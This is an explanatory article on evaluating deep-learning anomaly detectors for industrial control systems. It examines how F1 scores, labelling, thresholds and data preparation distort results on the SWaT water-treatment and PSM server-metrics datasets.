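# Deep-learning anomaly detection for industrial control systems: what SWaT and PSM scores measure and where they mislead

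## How an anomaly detector for a plant is built and tested

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the sensors, actuators, controllers and operator screens that run a physical process such as water treatment or power generation. An anomaly detector automatically searches a working plant's measurements for abnormal behaviour. It scores each moment by how unusual the measurements look and raises an alarm when the score is high enough. An attack can set off the alarm, but so can a worn valve or a mistyped setting.

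Many recent detectors use deep learning (neural networks with many layers) to learn a plant's normal behaviour from recordings instead of from an engineer's equations. Researchers compare them mostly on a few public datasets. Two of the most used are SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), from a small research plant in Singapore, and PSM (Pooled Server Metrics), from eBay's application servers rather than a plant. The main result is usually an F1 score, a number between 0 and 1, and the same trained model can get quite different scores depending on how it is tested. The example of a single water tank can explain most of what goes into the score.

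### A tank, a pump and a controller

In a simple example, the water in a tank should stay between 500 and 800 millimetres deep. A level sensor measures the depth and sends the value to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that repeatedly runs a short control program. The PLC switches the inlet pump on when the depth falls below 500 and off when it rises above 800. Pumps, valves, breakers and motors are actuators, devices that turn commands into physical changes. The two limits are set points, which operators can change from a screen in the control room. The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes this arrangement of sensor, controller and actuator as a control loop, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. A real plant has many such loops, and some supply the set points of others.

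The historian is a central database that stores the value of every sensor and the state of every actuator at regular intervals, say once a second. For the tank, one row might hold the time, a level of 642 mm, an inflow of 2.4 cubic metres an hour and the pump state "on". The detector works from these rows, which are not clean. *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems* (Raman, Ahmed and Mathur, 2021), which draws on experiments at the SWaT plant, lists human error, transmission delays and lost network packets among the sources of noise and glitches that cause false alarms.

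### Why operators look at the process itself

Suppose an attacker gets between the sensor and the PLC and, while the pump is running, replaces the true level with a constant 600. The PLC never receives a value above 800, so it never stops the pump, and the tank overflows. No component has failed, since the PLC runs its intended program, the messages are correctly formatted, and the pump follows a valid command. Raman and colleagues point out more generally that a firewall breach can go undetected while the attacker manipulates process data and the PLCs issue harmful commands in response.

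Plants cannot easily close the gap with stronger network protection. Industrial equipment stays in service for up to 30 years and often has too little processing power for encryption, according to *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 609 papers on industrial intrusion detection. The usual form of Modbus, a widely used industrial protocol, does not authenticate messages, so a device cannot distinguish a forged message from a real one. The FBI reports AI-enabled campaigns since at least October across several critical infrastructure sectors in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning of 5 December whose title uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. However, the intrusions it describes target accounts and data, not plant controls.

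The attack on the tank leaves a trace in the historian. The pump is on and the flow meter shows water coming in, but the recorded level does not move, a combination that normal operation does not produce. Process data are attractive because, as Lamberts and colleagues note, a detector that uses them can pick up the physical consequence of an attack whatever route the attacker took. But the historian stores the forged level, not the true one, so the detector can expose the forgery only because other signals contradict it. An attacker who also forges the inflow, or who keeps each change within the sensor's ordinary noise, leaves much less to detect.

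Process monitoring is best treated as an addition to network monitoring. In *Assessment of Cyber-Physical Intrusion Detection and Classification for Industrial Control Systems* (2022), adding physical process data to network data improved detection of every attack type considered. That result comes from one dataset and from models trained on examples of the attacks, whereas most detectors tested on SWaT are trained without them.

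### Training on normal operation only

A detector can learn from examples of both normal operation and attacks, or from normal operation alone. Learning from both works very well as long as the attacks stay the same. Raman and colleagues describe a neural network trained on both kinds of SWaT data that detected more than 99.93% of the known attacks without a false alarm, but failed to detect attacks absent from its training data. Examples of every possible attack can't be collected, because an attacker could tamper with too many combinations of components to stage them all. Few owners of a working plant will let anyone attack it to obtain training data.

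Normal data, by contrast, accumulate in the historian every day. The standard approach is therefore to fit a model to a recording in which nothing went wrong and to treat departures from that model as suspect. In principle, such a model can catch an attack that nobody has seen before. The drawback is that "normal" then means "whatever happened during the training recording". If the operators later run the tank between 400 and 700 for good reasons, the detector may well raise an alarm.

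This approach has several names. Lamberts and colleagues call it behaviour-based detection, Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues call it unsupervised detection in *Position* (2024), and other authors call it "semi-supervised" or "one-class". Under any of these names, researchers may still use attack labels somewhere in the procedure, so it helps to check where each test uses them. In its SWaT experiments, *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) fits the detector only to normal samples but sets the alarm threshold using labelled data that includes attacks.

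### The test, step by step

A benchmark test starts with two recordings from the same plant. The training recording contains only normal operation. The test recording contains normal operation and anomalies, with each time step labeled 0 for normal or 1 for anomalous. An unbroken stretch of 1s is an event, such as one attack.

The researchers first fit the model to the training recording. Usually the model learns either to predict the next readings from the recent past or to compress the readings and reconstruct them. Then they run it over the test recording. At each time step *t* the model gives an expected value for every signal, and the difference between the observed and the expected value is the residual:

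residual(*t*) = observed(*t*) − expected(*t*)

With the pump running, the model might expect a level of 652 mm where the historian holds 600, which makes a residual of −52 mm. A plant with 50 signals yields 50 residuals every second. A scoring rule condenses them, sometimes together with those of earlier seconds, into one number, the anomaly score. The detector raises an alarm whenever this score exceeds the threshold:

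alarm(*t*) = 1 if score(*t*) > threshold, otherwise 0

*Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model, the scoring rule and the alarm rule as separate parts of the pipeline. This separation matters in practice because a researcher can change the scoring rule or the threshold in minutes without retraining the model.

The last step is to compare the alarms with the labels and count the matches and mismatches. All of this happens after the recording is complete, with the labels in the same file. An operator in a control room has no labels and has to use a threshold that someone chose beforehand.

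### Counting right and wrong seconds

A hypothetical test recording of the tank lasts 1,000 seconds. An attacker freezes the level reading from second 401 to second 500, so 100 seconds are labelled "anomalous" and 900 "normal". The detector raises its alarm only at second 441. The alarm stays on until second 520 because the water needs 20 seconds after the attack to return to its usual range. The detector also raised a 10-second alarm earlier in the recording, when the pump started up roughly. The 90 seconds of alarm divide as follows.

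| | Label: anomalous (100 s) | Label: normal (900 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm (90 s) | 60 true positives (TP) | 30 false positives (FP) |
| No alarm (910 s) | 40 false negatives (FN) | 870 true negatives (TN) |

The usual measures all come from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 60 / 90 = 0.67 | Share of the alarm time that was justified |
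| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 60 / 100 = 0.60 | Share of the anomalous time that raised an alarm |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 120 / 190 = 0.63 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 30 / 900 = 0.033 | Share of the normal time that raised an alarm |

Lowering the threshold can only raise recall or leave it unchanged, and it usually lowers precision. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the smaller value, so perfect recall cannot make up for very low precision. An alarm that never switched off would have a recall of 1 on this recording, a precision of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.18, so an F1 of 0.18 here is no evidence that a detector works. The same baseline is worth calculating for any dataset before judging a score on it.

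Accuracy, the share of seconds on which alarm and label agree, is a poor measure of a detector when anomalies are rare. The detector above reaches 0.93, but one that never raised an alarm would still reach 0.90.

A percentage of "false alarms" is also easy to misread. Raman and colleagues report 56.32% for one classical method on SWaT, meaning that 56.32% of its alerts were false. This is one minus precision, not the false-positive rate. In the tank recording, the same 30 seconds of false alarms make up 33% of the alarm time and 3.3% of the normal time. Both figures are correct, so a reported percentage is of little use without a statement of which one it is.

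Even 3.3% is a lot for the people who have to respond, since it comes to 48 minutes of false alarm over a full day of normal operation. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance led by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), lists false alarms among the risks of AI in plants because they distract operators and can cause needless downtime. F1 does not measure this burden directly because its formula leaves out true negatives.

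### What can change the score when the model does not

Almost every step in this test has more than one accepted method, and several of these choices change the final score even when the trained model stays the same.

A detector's F1 score depends partly on the share of attacks in the test data. If recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, a larger share of attacks raises precision, and therefore F1. *PhaseNet++* (2026) tests on SWaT with 2,080 windows (short runs of consecutive time steps) of normal data and 546 windows with attacks. About a fifth of the windows therefore contain attacks, far more than any plant should expect.

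Labelling involves judgement. In the tank example, the 20 seconds of alarm after the attack count as false positives because the label ends when the attacker stops. If the label ran until the water returned to its normal range, they would count as true positives. This is a difficulty with SWaT because, as Lamberts and colleagues point out, the effects of an attack can appear late and outlast it.

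The scoring rule has to put residuals on a common scale before combining them, since some are in millimetres and others in cubic metres an hour. Sarfraz and colleagues describe two usual ways of rescaling, one based on the mean and standard deviation and the other on the median and the spread of the middle half of the values, and warn that the choice can affect detection. The designer must also decide whether to take the largest rescaled residual or some kind of average, and whether to smooth the result over time.

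Researchers have the most obvious freedom in choosing the threshold. *PhaseNet++* sets it at the 99th percentile of the scores on validation data, which are set aside from training for such settings, so it needs no attack labels for this step. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* uses labelled validation data to find a threshold that gives a good F1. Sarfraz and colleagues define F1 as the best value over all possible thresholds on the test recording itself. This measures how well the scores could separate attacks from normal operation if operators knew the right threshold in advance, which they don't in a control room. Some detectors also adjust the threshold as the data change, which helps when normal behaviour changes but, according to *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (2026), may make the threshold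 react to noise.

Researchers also have to decide what to count when they score a detector. The tank example counted seconds. Other tests count windows or whole events, or apply point adjustment, which credits the detector with an entire event if it flagged any time step in it. In the window-based part of *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, a window of 30 time steps counts as anomalous if any of them falls within an attack. Other detectors in the same work are scored on single time steps, so their F1 scores measure a different quantity from the window-based scores.

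Finally, researchers choose which measures to report. The survey *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) observes that no evaluation standard has won general acceptance. Of 354 earlier papers in which Lamberts and colleagues found at least one of accuracy, precision, recall and F1, only 82 gave all four. A reader can calculate the numbers of true and false positives and negatives from second-by-second precision and recall if the numbers of anomalous and normal seconds in the test recording are also known, but not from an F1 score alone. For example, a recall of 0.60 on 100 anomalous seconds means 60 true positives, and a precision of 0.67 then means about 30 false positives.

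## What SWaT contains and how it is prepared

SWaT is a recording of a small water-treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The plant produces about 19 litres of filtered water a minute, and the university's iTrust centre runs it as a research testbed that it can attack safely. In December 2015, researchers ran the plant around the clock for eleven days and attacked it during the later days. iTrust's official data page, *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, lists several later recordings, but *DKD-KAN* (2026), a paper on a lightweight attack detector, reports that the 2015 release is still the most commonly studied.

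### Six stages and 51 signals

The plant has six stages, each with its own controller (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017, *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*).

| Stage | What happens | Some of its signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tank takes in raw water | Level LIT-101, inlet valve MV-101, outlet pump P-101 |
| 2 | Analysers check the water and pumps add chemicals | Conductivity AIT-201, salt-dosing pump P-201 |
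| 3 | Fine membranes filter the water (ultrafiltration) | Tank level LIT-301, feed pump P-302 |
| 4 | Ultraviolet lamps destroy the remaining chlorine | Tank level LIT-401, lamp UV-401 |
| 5 | Reverse osmosis removes inorganic impurities | Flow meters FIT-501 to FIT-504 |
| 6 | Tanks hold treated water and water for cleaning the stage 3 membranes | Backwash flow FIT-601, backwash pump P-602 |

The letters in a signal's name give the type of device, and the first digit gives the stage. LIT is a level transmitter, FIT a flow meter, AIT a chemical analyser, MV a motorised valve and P a pump. SWaT has 25 sensors and 26 actuators. Some actuator signals carry little or no information. Eight belong to backup pumps, which run only when the main pump stops, and one (P-603) belongs to a device that was not yet installed.

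The historian stored all 51 values once a second, which gave 946,722 rows. Goh and colleagues describe seven days of normal operation followed by four days with attacks, and most later papers repeat this. The row counts of the released files don't match, because seven days would make 604,800 rows and the normal file has at most 496,800, or 5.75 days. The attack file has 449,919 rows, or 5.2 days, and runs into January 2016. *TimeSeAD* (Wagner, Michels and colleagues, 2023), a critical study of anomaly-detection benchmarks, gives the split as six normal days and five with attacks, which is closer.

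### How an attack entered the data

The attackers worked from inside the plant's network. They intercepted messages on the way to the controllers and replaced the sensor values in them, so the controllers acted on false readings. Goh and colleagues count 36 attacks, of which 26 targeted a single point in the plant and ten involved several components or stages.

One attack, on the evening of 29 December, was meant to make the stage 1 tank overflow. At 6:30 pm the attackers shut off P-101, the pump that carries water out of the tank, and fixed the reported level, LIT-101, at 700 mm. The controller presumably closes the inlet valve only at a higher level, so water could keep coming in, as in the frozen-level attack on the example tank. The attackers stopped at 6:42 pm, but the level readings were visibly disturbed over the next hour and took nearly two hours to settle.

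In another attack, the attackers raised the reported level (LIT-301) of the stage 3 tank to 1,100 mm for seven minutes. The controller responded by pumping water on to stage 4, and the true level fell below its low mark. A longer attack could have emptied the tank and damaged the pumps.

Researchers then labelled the rows by hand, using a log of when each attack started and ended. The 12 minutes of false readings in the overflow attack therefore count as anomalous, but the long recovery afterwards counts as normal.

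### Why papers disagree about the number of attacks

iTrust gives 41 attacks, Goh and colleagues give 36, and many test results refer to 35. All three figures are defensible.

SWaT's official list has 41 attacks, but the labels mark only 35 events. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (Kim, Yun and Kim, 2019) reports that five of the attacks (numbers 5, 9, 12, 15 and 18) had no physical effect, which leaves 36. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains that two of the remaining attacks followed each other so closely that their labels form a single event.

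Even the 36 include some that no detector could find in the process data. Kim and colleagues name three:

- Attack 4 opened a valve, MV-504, that is not among the 51 signals.
- Attack 14 failed because the tank was already full.
- Attack 29 tried to start three dosing pumps, but mechanical interlocks kept them off and nothing changed in the data.

The rows from these attacks are still labelled "anomalous". A detector that raises an alarm during one of them does so by chance or in response to something else, so a claim to have detected all 36 attacks should make a reader suspicious. Garg and colleagues found further discrepancies in the official attack list. One labelled event has start and end times that match no entry in the list, and the stated target of another matches no recorded signal.

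### One event holds two thirds of the anomalous time

Goh and colleagues write that the attacks lasted from a few minutes to an hour, but the labels contain one event of 35,900 seconds, or almost ten hours. We can calculate this length from the shortened version that Garg and colleagues made. They kept 550 seconds of the event and discarded the rest, which reduced the test recording from 449,919 rows to 414,569. At one row per second, they removed 35,350 seconds.

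Kim and colleagues identify the longest attack as number 28, on the stage 3 feed pump P-302, and give its length as 9.5 hours. It began one second after attack 27. The labels probably combine the two attacks, which would account for the missing half hour.

The attack file has 54,621 anomalous seconds, 12.14% of the total. The long event takes up 35,900 of them and leaves 18,721 for the other 34 events. Suppose a detector flags every second of the long event and nothing else:

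precision = 35,900 / 35,900 = 1

recall = 35,900 / 54,621 = 0.66

F1 = (2 × 35,900) / (2 × 35,900 + 0 + 18,721) = 0.79

A second detector that flagged the other 34 events in full, missed the long one and raised no false alarms would have a recall of 0.34 and an F1 of 0.51. This point-wise F1 is well below that of the first detector, which found only one event.

Published results often resemble the first case. *PhaseNet++* quotes SWaT scores for six earlier detectors tested second by second, and five of them have precision above 0.96 and recall between 0.56 and 0.68. These totals don't show which seconds a detector flagged, but this combination is a good reason to ask for results by event.

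Garg and colleagues shortened the event because every detector's score depended heavily on whether it caught this one attack. They chose 550 seconds to match the average length of the others. The change lowers the anomalous share of the test recording from 12.14% to 4.65%, and it lowers the F1 of a detector that finds only this event from 0.79 to 0.06.

This repair makes the recording jump from the tenth minute of the attack to the moment after its end, roughly ten hours later. A model that predicts each reading from the previous ones may react to that artificial jump. Scores from the shortened recording also aren't comparable with those from the full one, and a reader who sees only "SWaT" in a results table can't tell which recording was used.

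### Normal operation changes between the two files

Detectors trained only on normal data rely on normal behaviour staying the same after training, but in SWaT it changes between the training and test data. This change is called distribution shift. *DAICS* (Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa, 2020) reports that readings from AIT-201, the stage 2 conductivity sensor, range from 251 to 272 microsiemens per centimetre in the training data and from 168 to 267 in the test data, with a very different distribution.

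The training values span 21 units, and a reading of 200 is more than twice that distance below the lowest of them. A detector is therefore likely to raise an alarm at this reading, even when it is labelled "normal".

The cause is less clear, and the recording alone isn't enough to determine it. Kim and colleagues noticed that their model's errors on AIT-201 rose at a certain point and never came back down, and that P-201, the pump that doses salt, changed state in the test data but never in the training data. Because the salt dose affects conductivity, they guess that the plant had moved into a new but normal condition. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the attacks themselves permanently changed the plant's behaviour. If Kim and colleagues are right, the detector needs newer training data, whereas Wagner and colleagues' explanation would mean that the labels are wrong, because part of the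 "normal" time shows the consequences of an attack.

Backup equipment causes a simpler kind of shift. The backup pump P-102 stays off throughout the training data but runs during normal operation in the test data. A model trained on this data cannot learn that P-102 runs when the main pump stops.

The after-effects of attacks add to the problem. In the overflow attack on LIT-101, suppose the level took 110 minutes to settle after the attack ended, and a detector kept its alarm on from the start of the attack until then. The detector would have 720 true positives and 6,600 false positives, a precision of 0.10, although an operator would probably consider the whole alarm correct.

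Some effects of an attack also appear after its label ends. Wagner and colleagues show a spike in the signal of pump P-403 shortly after a labelled attack has ended. Nothing like it occurs in the training data, so a good detector ought to flag it, but doing so counts as a false positive because the spike is labelled normal.

Kim and colleagues deal with this by counting an alarm as correct if it comes within 15 minutes of an attack's end. The allowance is reasonable, but they chose its length themselves, and some of their alarms ran on for longer. Wagner and colleagues object to such allowances in general because imprecise detectors also benefit from them. They would rather correct the labels, but the field has not adopted any corrected set.

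### Preparation choices that change the score

Researchers usually trim, downsample, select and split the data before giving it to a model, and each step can change the result.

Goh and colleagues emptied all the tanks before recording, and the plant needed five to six hours to reach its working state. iTrust offers two versions of the file of normal operation. Version 0 has 496,800 rows and begins with 30 minutes in which the plant was draining a storage tank, so the recorded level changes even though the flow meters show no flow in or out. Version 1 omits those minutes and has 495,000 rows. Training a model on version 0 therefore presents a mismatch between level and flow as normal, although the same kind of mismatch can reveal a forged reading.

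Many researchers remove more of the start-up period. Wagner and colleagues remove a further 4.5 hours, and *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), which trains detectors across several sites without pooling their data, removes the first six hours. Garg and colleagues use a training recording of 473,400 rows, exactly six hours shorter than version 1, and Kim and colleagues use one of 480,800 rows. A model trained on the start-up period learns to treat nearly empty tanks as normal, so it could miss an attack that drains one.

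*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* keeps only every fifth second of data. The share of anomalous rows stays about the same, but a window of 100 rows now covers more than eight minutes instead of 100 seconds, which helps a model capture slow changes in tank levels. The shortest event, which lasts about 100 seconds, is reduced to about 20 rows. Other researchers keep every tenth second, which leaves about 10 rows for that event.

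Papers differ in which of SWaT's 51 signals they keep. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* drops seven that never change in its data and keeps 44. Garg and colleagues keep all 51, including 14 pump signals that are constant in the training data, because those pumps may change state during the test. P-102 is constant in training but is the direct target of one of the attacks, so a rule that drops every signal that is constant in training would remove it. Using the test data to decide which signals to keep avoids this mistake, but an operator wouldn't have that information in advance. Kim and colleagues leave out stage 6 because their version of it has only two signals.

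Some researchers build a new test set. *PhaseNet++* sets aside part of the normal data and adds only the attack rows from the attack file. No window therefore contains the original transition into or out of an attack, and attacks that were hours apart can end up next to each other. If the rows are in their original order, about two thirds of the 546 attack windows come from a single long attack.

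Its training, validation and test portions contain 1,387,098 normal rows in total, exactly the sum of version 0 (496,800), version 1 (495,000) and the normal rows of the attack file (395,298). Since version 1 is a copy of version 0 without its first half hour, the combined data very probably contains most of the normal recording twice. Depending on how the split was made, copies of the same second may be in both training and test data.

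Two trivial detectors show how much the choice of test set matters. One flags every time point as anomalous, and the other flags only the long event, or the part of it that remains in the test set.

| Test set | Anomalous share | F1, alarm always on | F1, long event only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack file | 12.1% of seconds | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| Garg and colleagues | 4.6% of seconds | 0.09 | 0.06 |
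| *PhaseNet++* | 20.8% of windows | 0.34 | about 0.79 |

A paper may even use a different recording and different labels under the same name. *Ti-iLSTM* (Joshi, Zahid and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of about 0.98 on SWaT for a model small enough to run on a PLC. It uses the July 2019 release, which has three hours of normal operation and one hour with six attacks, but not the release's attack labels. It labels a moment anomalous if it breaks one of three rules, for example if valve MV-101 is open but flow meter FIT-101 reads almost zero. Both of those signals are among the model's ten inputs. The score measures how well the model reproduces the rules. That is a legitimate aim for a device with limited computing power, but it doesn't show how well the model detects attacks.

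The most important choice in preparing SWaT may be whether to split the rows into training and test sets by time or at random. Readings one second apart are almost identical, so in a random split most test rows have a near-copy in the training data, and a model can do well by memorizing the training rows.

*AquaSense-ICS* (2026) measured the effect on another water dataset, using a classifier trained on labelled examples. The same type of model had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of 0.976 with a random split and 0.341 when it was trained on earlier data and tested on later data. The second figure comes from a single run, and some of the drop may reflect real changes in the plant over time. A detector has to cope with those changes, though, so the lower figure is the better guide to performance in use.

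*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* splits the rows at random for ten of its eleven detectors, with 70% for training, 15% for choosing the threshold and 15% for testing. The detectors learn only from the normal rows in the training part. For a normal test second with normal neighbours, the chance that at least one of the two adjacent seconds is in the training data is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. Normal test data therefore resembles the training data more closely than future data would, which tends to reduce false alarms. Attack rows in the test part also have close neighbours in the labelled data used to choose the threshold.

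The paper describes a pool of rows from both the normal and the attack file, but its total of 449,919 rows is the length of the attack file alone, and 395,298 is the number of normal rows in that file. The separate normal recording therefore seems to have been left out. If so, these ten detectors learned normal operation from the hours between and after the attacks, and the shift in AIT-201 is largely absent from the test. *DKD-KAN* gives the same two counts for the whole dataset, so the confusion appears in more than one paper.

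The eleventh detector, which works on sequences, keeps the rows in time order. It trains on the first 70% of the normal file, sets its threshold on the first half of the attack file, and is tested on the second half. This procedure is much closer to real use, but it has a weakness peculiar to SWaT. The long event lies near the middle of the attack file, so the exact position of the cut can determine which half gets most of the anomalous seconds.

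### Should researchers stop using SWaT?

Wagner and colleagues conclude that results on SWaT are "highly unreliable" and that the dataset is not suited to evaluating detectors for multivariate time series. Their main reasons are the delayed and lasting effects of attacks, the marked change in the second half of the test data, and the long event, which lasts 35,900 time steps. Most models look at fewer than 100 steps at once, so nearly every window inside that event contains only attack data. This puts methods that need normal data for comparison at a disadvantage. They also doubt that better labels would be enough, because extending the labels to cover the after-effects would lengthen anomalies that already take up more of the test set than rare events should.

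Sarfraz and colleagues argue that complex models do little more on the field's current datasets than simple linear ones, and they call for new, harder datasets. If the current datasets are easy or faulty, better scores on them are not evidence of better detectors.

The best argument for keeping SWaT is that researchers know what was done to the plant and when. Goh and colleagues point out that anyone labelling faults or attacks in data from a real industrial site has to guess. In *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) use SWaT's list of the sensors the attackers targeted to test methods that identify which sensors are responsible for an alarm. Few public recordings from industrial plants include such a list.

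The long event can distort this kind of test as well. Mishra and colleagues average their main score over all anomalous windows. If the windows are evenly spaced, about two thirds of them come from the long event, so a method's score depends mostly on how well it handles that event. Averaging over events instead would avoid this.

SWaT is also useful for comparing the same detector's performance under different conditions. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* adds attack rows to the training data and measures how far each detector's performance falls. Errors in the test labels affect the scores both with and without the added rows, so the size of the fall can be informative even when neither score is reliable on its own. The paper limits its conclusions to the dataset and models it tested.

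Comparability with earlier work is probably the most common reason to use SWaT, but it is a weaker one. *PhaseNet++* uses SWaT as a widely adopted benchmark and lists its result alongside 13 earlier entries, but warns that the protocols differ too much for a direct comparison. If every paper prepares the data in its own way, using the same dataset does little to make their results comparable.

Some of SWaT's anomalies are harder to detect than others. Wagner and colleagues found that measuring how far a single signal strays from its training average could rival several deep models. They attributed this largely to the long event, and several smaller attacks did not stand out in the same signals. Mishra and colleagues found that normal and anomalous windows overlap considerably when a model compresses them into a few dimensions. Some of this overlap may come from attacks that are hard to see,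 and some from labels that mark failed attacks as anomalous and lasting damage as normal.

The case against SWaT is therefore strongest when researchers rank detectors by a single point-wise F1 score. It is much weaker when they report each event separately, keep the rows in time order and state which attacks left no trace. Even then, a ranking would cover only one plant and about 33 detectable attacks.

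iTrust's later recordings don't yet provide a replacement. The two 2019 releases with attacks have only one hour of attack data each. A run from December 2023 lasts 105 hours and contains no attacks, so it can't measure detection, but it could show how many false alarms a detector trained on the 2015 data raises eight years later. For 100 of those hours the plant was connected to WADI, a neighbouring water-distribution testbed, so some of the extra alarms would come from the new arrangement and not from age.

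## What PSM contains and what it can say about control systems

PSM (Pooled Server Metrics) is a recording from eBay's application servers, the computers that run the website's programs. Its creators published it in 2021 together with their own detector, and researchers now often use it alongside SWaT. It contains no data from tanks, pumps or industrial controllers, and nobody staged attacks on the servers to create it.

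### 25 measurements, one row per minute

PSM has 25 columns of measurements. *COMET* (2026), a paper on another detector, describes them as anonymised, so a user can't look up what a particular column measures. The survey *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) gives processor load and memory use as examples of the measurements.

The usual description, given for example in *GT-PSSM* (2026), is 13 weeks of training data and 8 weeks of test data. A copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, has 132,481 training rows and 87,841 test rows, with timestamps in minutes. A day has 1,440 minutes, and both counts fit a whole number of days almost exactly:

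132,481 = 92 × 1,440 + 1

87,841 = 61 × 1,440 + 1

PSM therefore has one row per minute for 92 days of training and 61 days of testing, so the test period is closer to nine weeks than eight. The close fit also suggests that no minutes are missing from either recording, though some cells within a row may be empty. Anyone testing on PSM should count the empty cells and report how they filled them, because replacing a missing processor load with zero makes the server look idle.

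Papers report different numbers of columns for PSM. *MSCENet* (2026) gives 26 in its text and 25 in its table, and the extra one is probably the timestamp. The survey *Deep Learning for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2022) lists 24 columns and 132,480 time steps, roughly the length of the training part alone. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* lists only ten columns. These differences are most likely errors in describing the same dataset, not signs of different versions.

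### Only the test period has labels

Each minute of the test recording has a single label, 0 or 1, for all 25 measurements, so the labels can't show whether a detector attributes an alarm to the right measurement. *MSCENet* gives the anomalous share as 27.8%, or about 24,400 minutes of the test recording (17 of its 61 days). It presents this as the share for the whole dataset, but the training period has no labels, so nobody can calculate a share for the whole dataset from the released data.

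eBay's *RANSynCoders* repository (2021) holds the data and the detector's code, but its page has no information about who labelled the test period or what rule they followed. Unlike SWaT's labellers, whoever labelled PSM had no log of staged attacks to work from, so Goh and colleagues' warning about guesswork applies here too. A server fault may build up over hours, so two careful engineers could mark its start at different minutes.

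*Training-Free Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2024) reports that anomalies occur in both the training and test periods of PSM, and concludes that researchers should treat it as a test of unsupervised detection, in which the training data may contain anomalies. The copy on Hugging Face could mislead users because it describes the training rows as "all normal" and labels each one 0, although it also explains that these zeros are not real labels.

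Hidden anomalies can distort the threshold as well as the model. *MSCENet* sets aside 26,497 of the training minutes for validation. If a researcher sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the validation scores, about 265 minutes lie above it. If those data include a five-hour outage whose 300 minutes have the highest scores, the threshold falls among the outage's own scores. The detector would then miss milder faults and even part of a similar outage. SWaT's separate normal recording largely avoids this problem, apart from the start-up period.

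### The problem eBay wanted to solve

Abdulaal, Liu and Lancewicki (2021), in *Practical Approach to Asynchronous Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection and Localization*, explain that eBay had too many signals for traditional statistical tools. Some of the deep-learning methods they tried needed labels for some of the data, and some worked poorly with large numbers of signals.

Many of the signals repeated regularly, but out of step with each other. As a simple example, suppose the load on server B follows the load on server A with a delay of two hours. With time *t* in hours and a daily cycle, their variations around the average could be:

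A(*t*) = sin(2π*t* / 24)

B(*t*) = sin(2π(*t* − 2) / 24)

The two values differ at most moments, even though B only repeats A after a delay. A model that processes each moment separately can easily fail to detect this relationship.

The eBay method lines up the signals before looking for anomalies. It trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the readings and reconstructs them. It then analyses the compressed version to find the main cycle lengths. A second network learns how far each signal is shifted within those cycles and produces a synchronised version. Several more autoencoders each receive a random subset of the synchronised signals, and a majority vote among them determines whether there is an anomaly and which signals are involved.

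Plants have delays too, since water pumped from one tank takes time to raise the level in the next. Abdulaal and colleagues mention utilities among the systems with regular, unsynchronised variations. But a tank's cycle of filling and emptying depends on flow rates and set points as well as any daily pattern of demand, so an attack can change the cycle's length. The method may not handle such a change, even though it worked on eBay's signals.

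When they released PSM, Abdulaal and colleagues also criticised how researchers evaluated detectors. They used the customary methods to compare their detector with earlier ones, then proposed an evaluation they considered more realistic. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023) cites Abdulaal and colleagues' paper among nine that found shortcomings in the common measures.

### How server data differ from plant data

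| | SWaT | PSM |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Research water-treatment plant | eBay application servers |
| Signals | 51 sensors and actuators | 25 anonymised server measurements |
| Interval between rows | 1 second | 1 minute |
| Training period | Less than 6 days, normal operation | 92 days, unlabelled, with some anomalies |
| Test period | 5.2 days | 61 days |
| Anomalous share of test | 12.1% | 27.8% |
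| Cause of anomalies | Staged attacks, with a log | Not staged |

The difference in sampling is easy to overlook because papers often use the same settings for both datasets. *MSCENet* uses windows of 100 rows, which cover 100 seconds of SWaT but 100 minutes of PSM. PSM has one row per minute, so it can't show whether a detector would react within seconds. At that rate, the 12-minute overflow attack on SWaT would take up only 12 rows, and the shortest SWaT event one or two.

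The larger share of anomalies makes high scores easier to reach. A detector like the one in the tank example, with a recall of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 1 in 30, would score higher if only the anomalous share of the test data increased.

| Test data | Anomalous share | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSM | 27.8% | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| SWaT | 12.1% | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| A hypothetical plant with rare anomalies | 1% | 0.15 | 0.24 |

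At the third site, about 85% of the alarm time would be false, although the detector is no worse than before. Even an alarm that never switched off would reach an F1 of about 0.43 on PSM.

A good PSM score, measured with a suitable baseline and counting rule, is evidence that a detector can find faults in correlated server measurements after learning from imperfect data. PSM also has an advantage over SWaT for studying false alarms, because its training period covers 13 full weeks and a model can learn how weekends differ from weekdays. SWaT's normal recording is shorter than a week. Industrial control systems also include ordinary computers, such as the one that runs the historian, and PSM may be a reasonable first test for detectors meant to monitor them.

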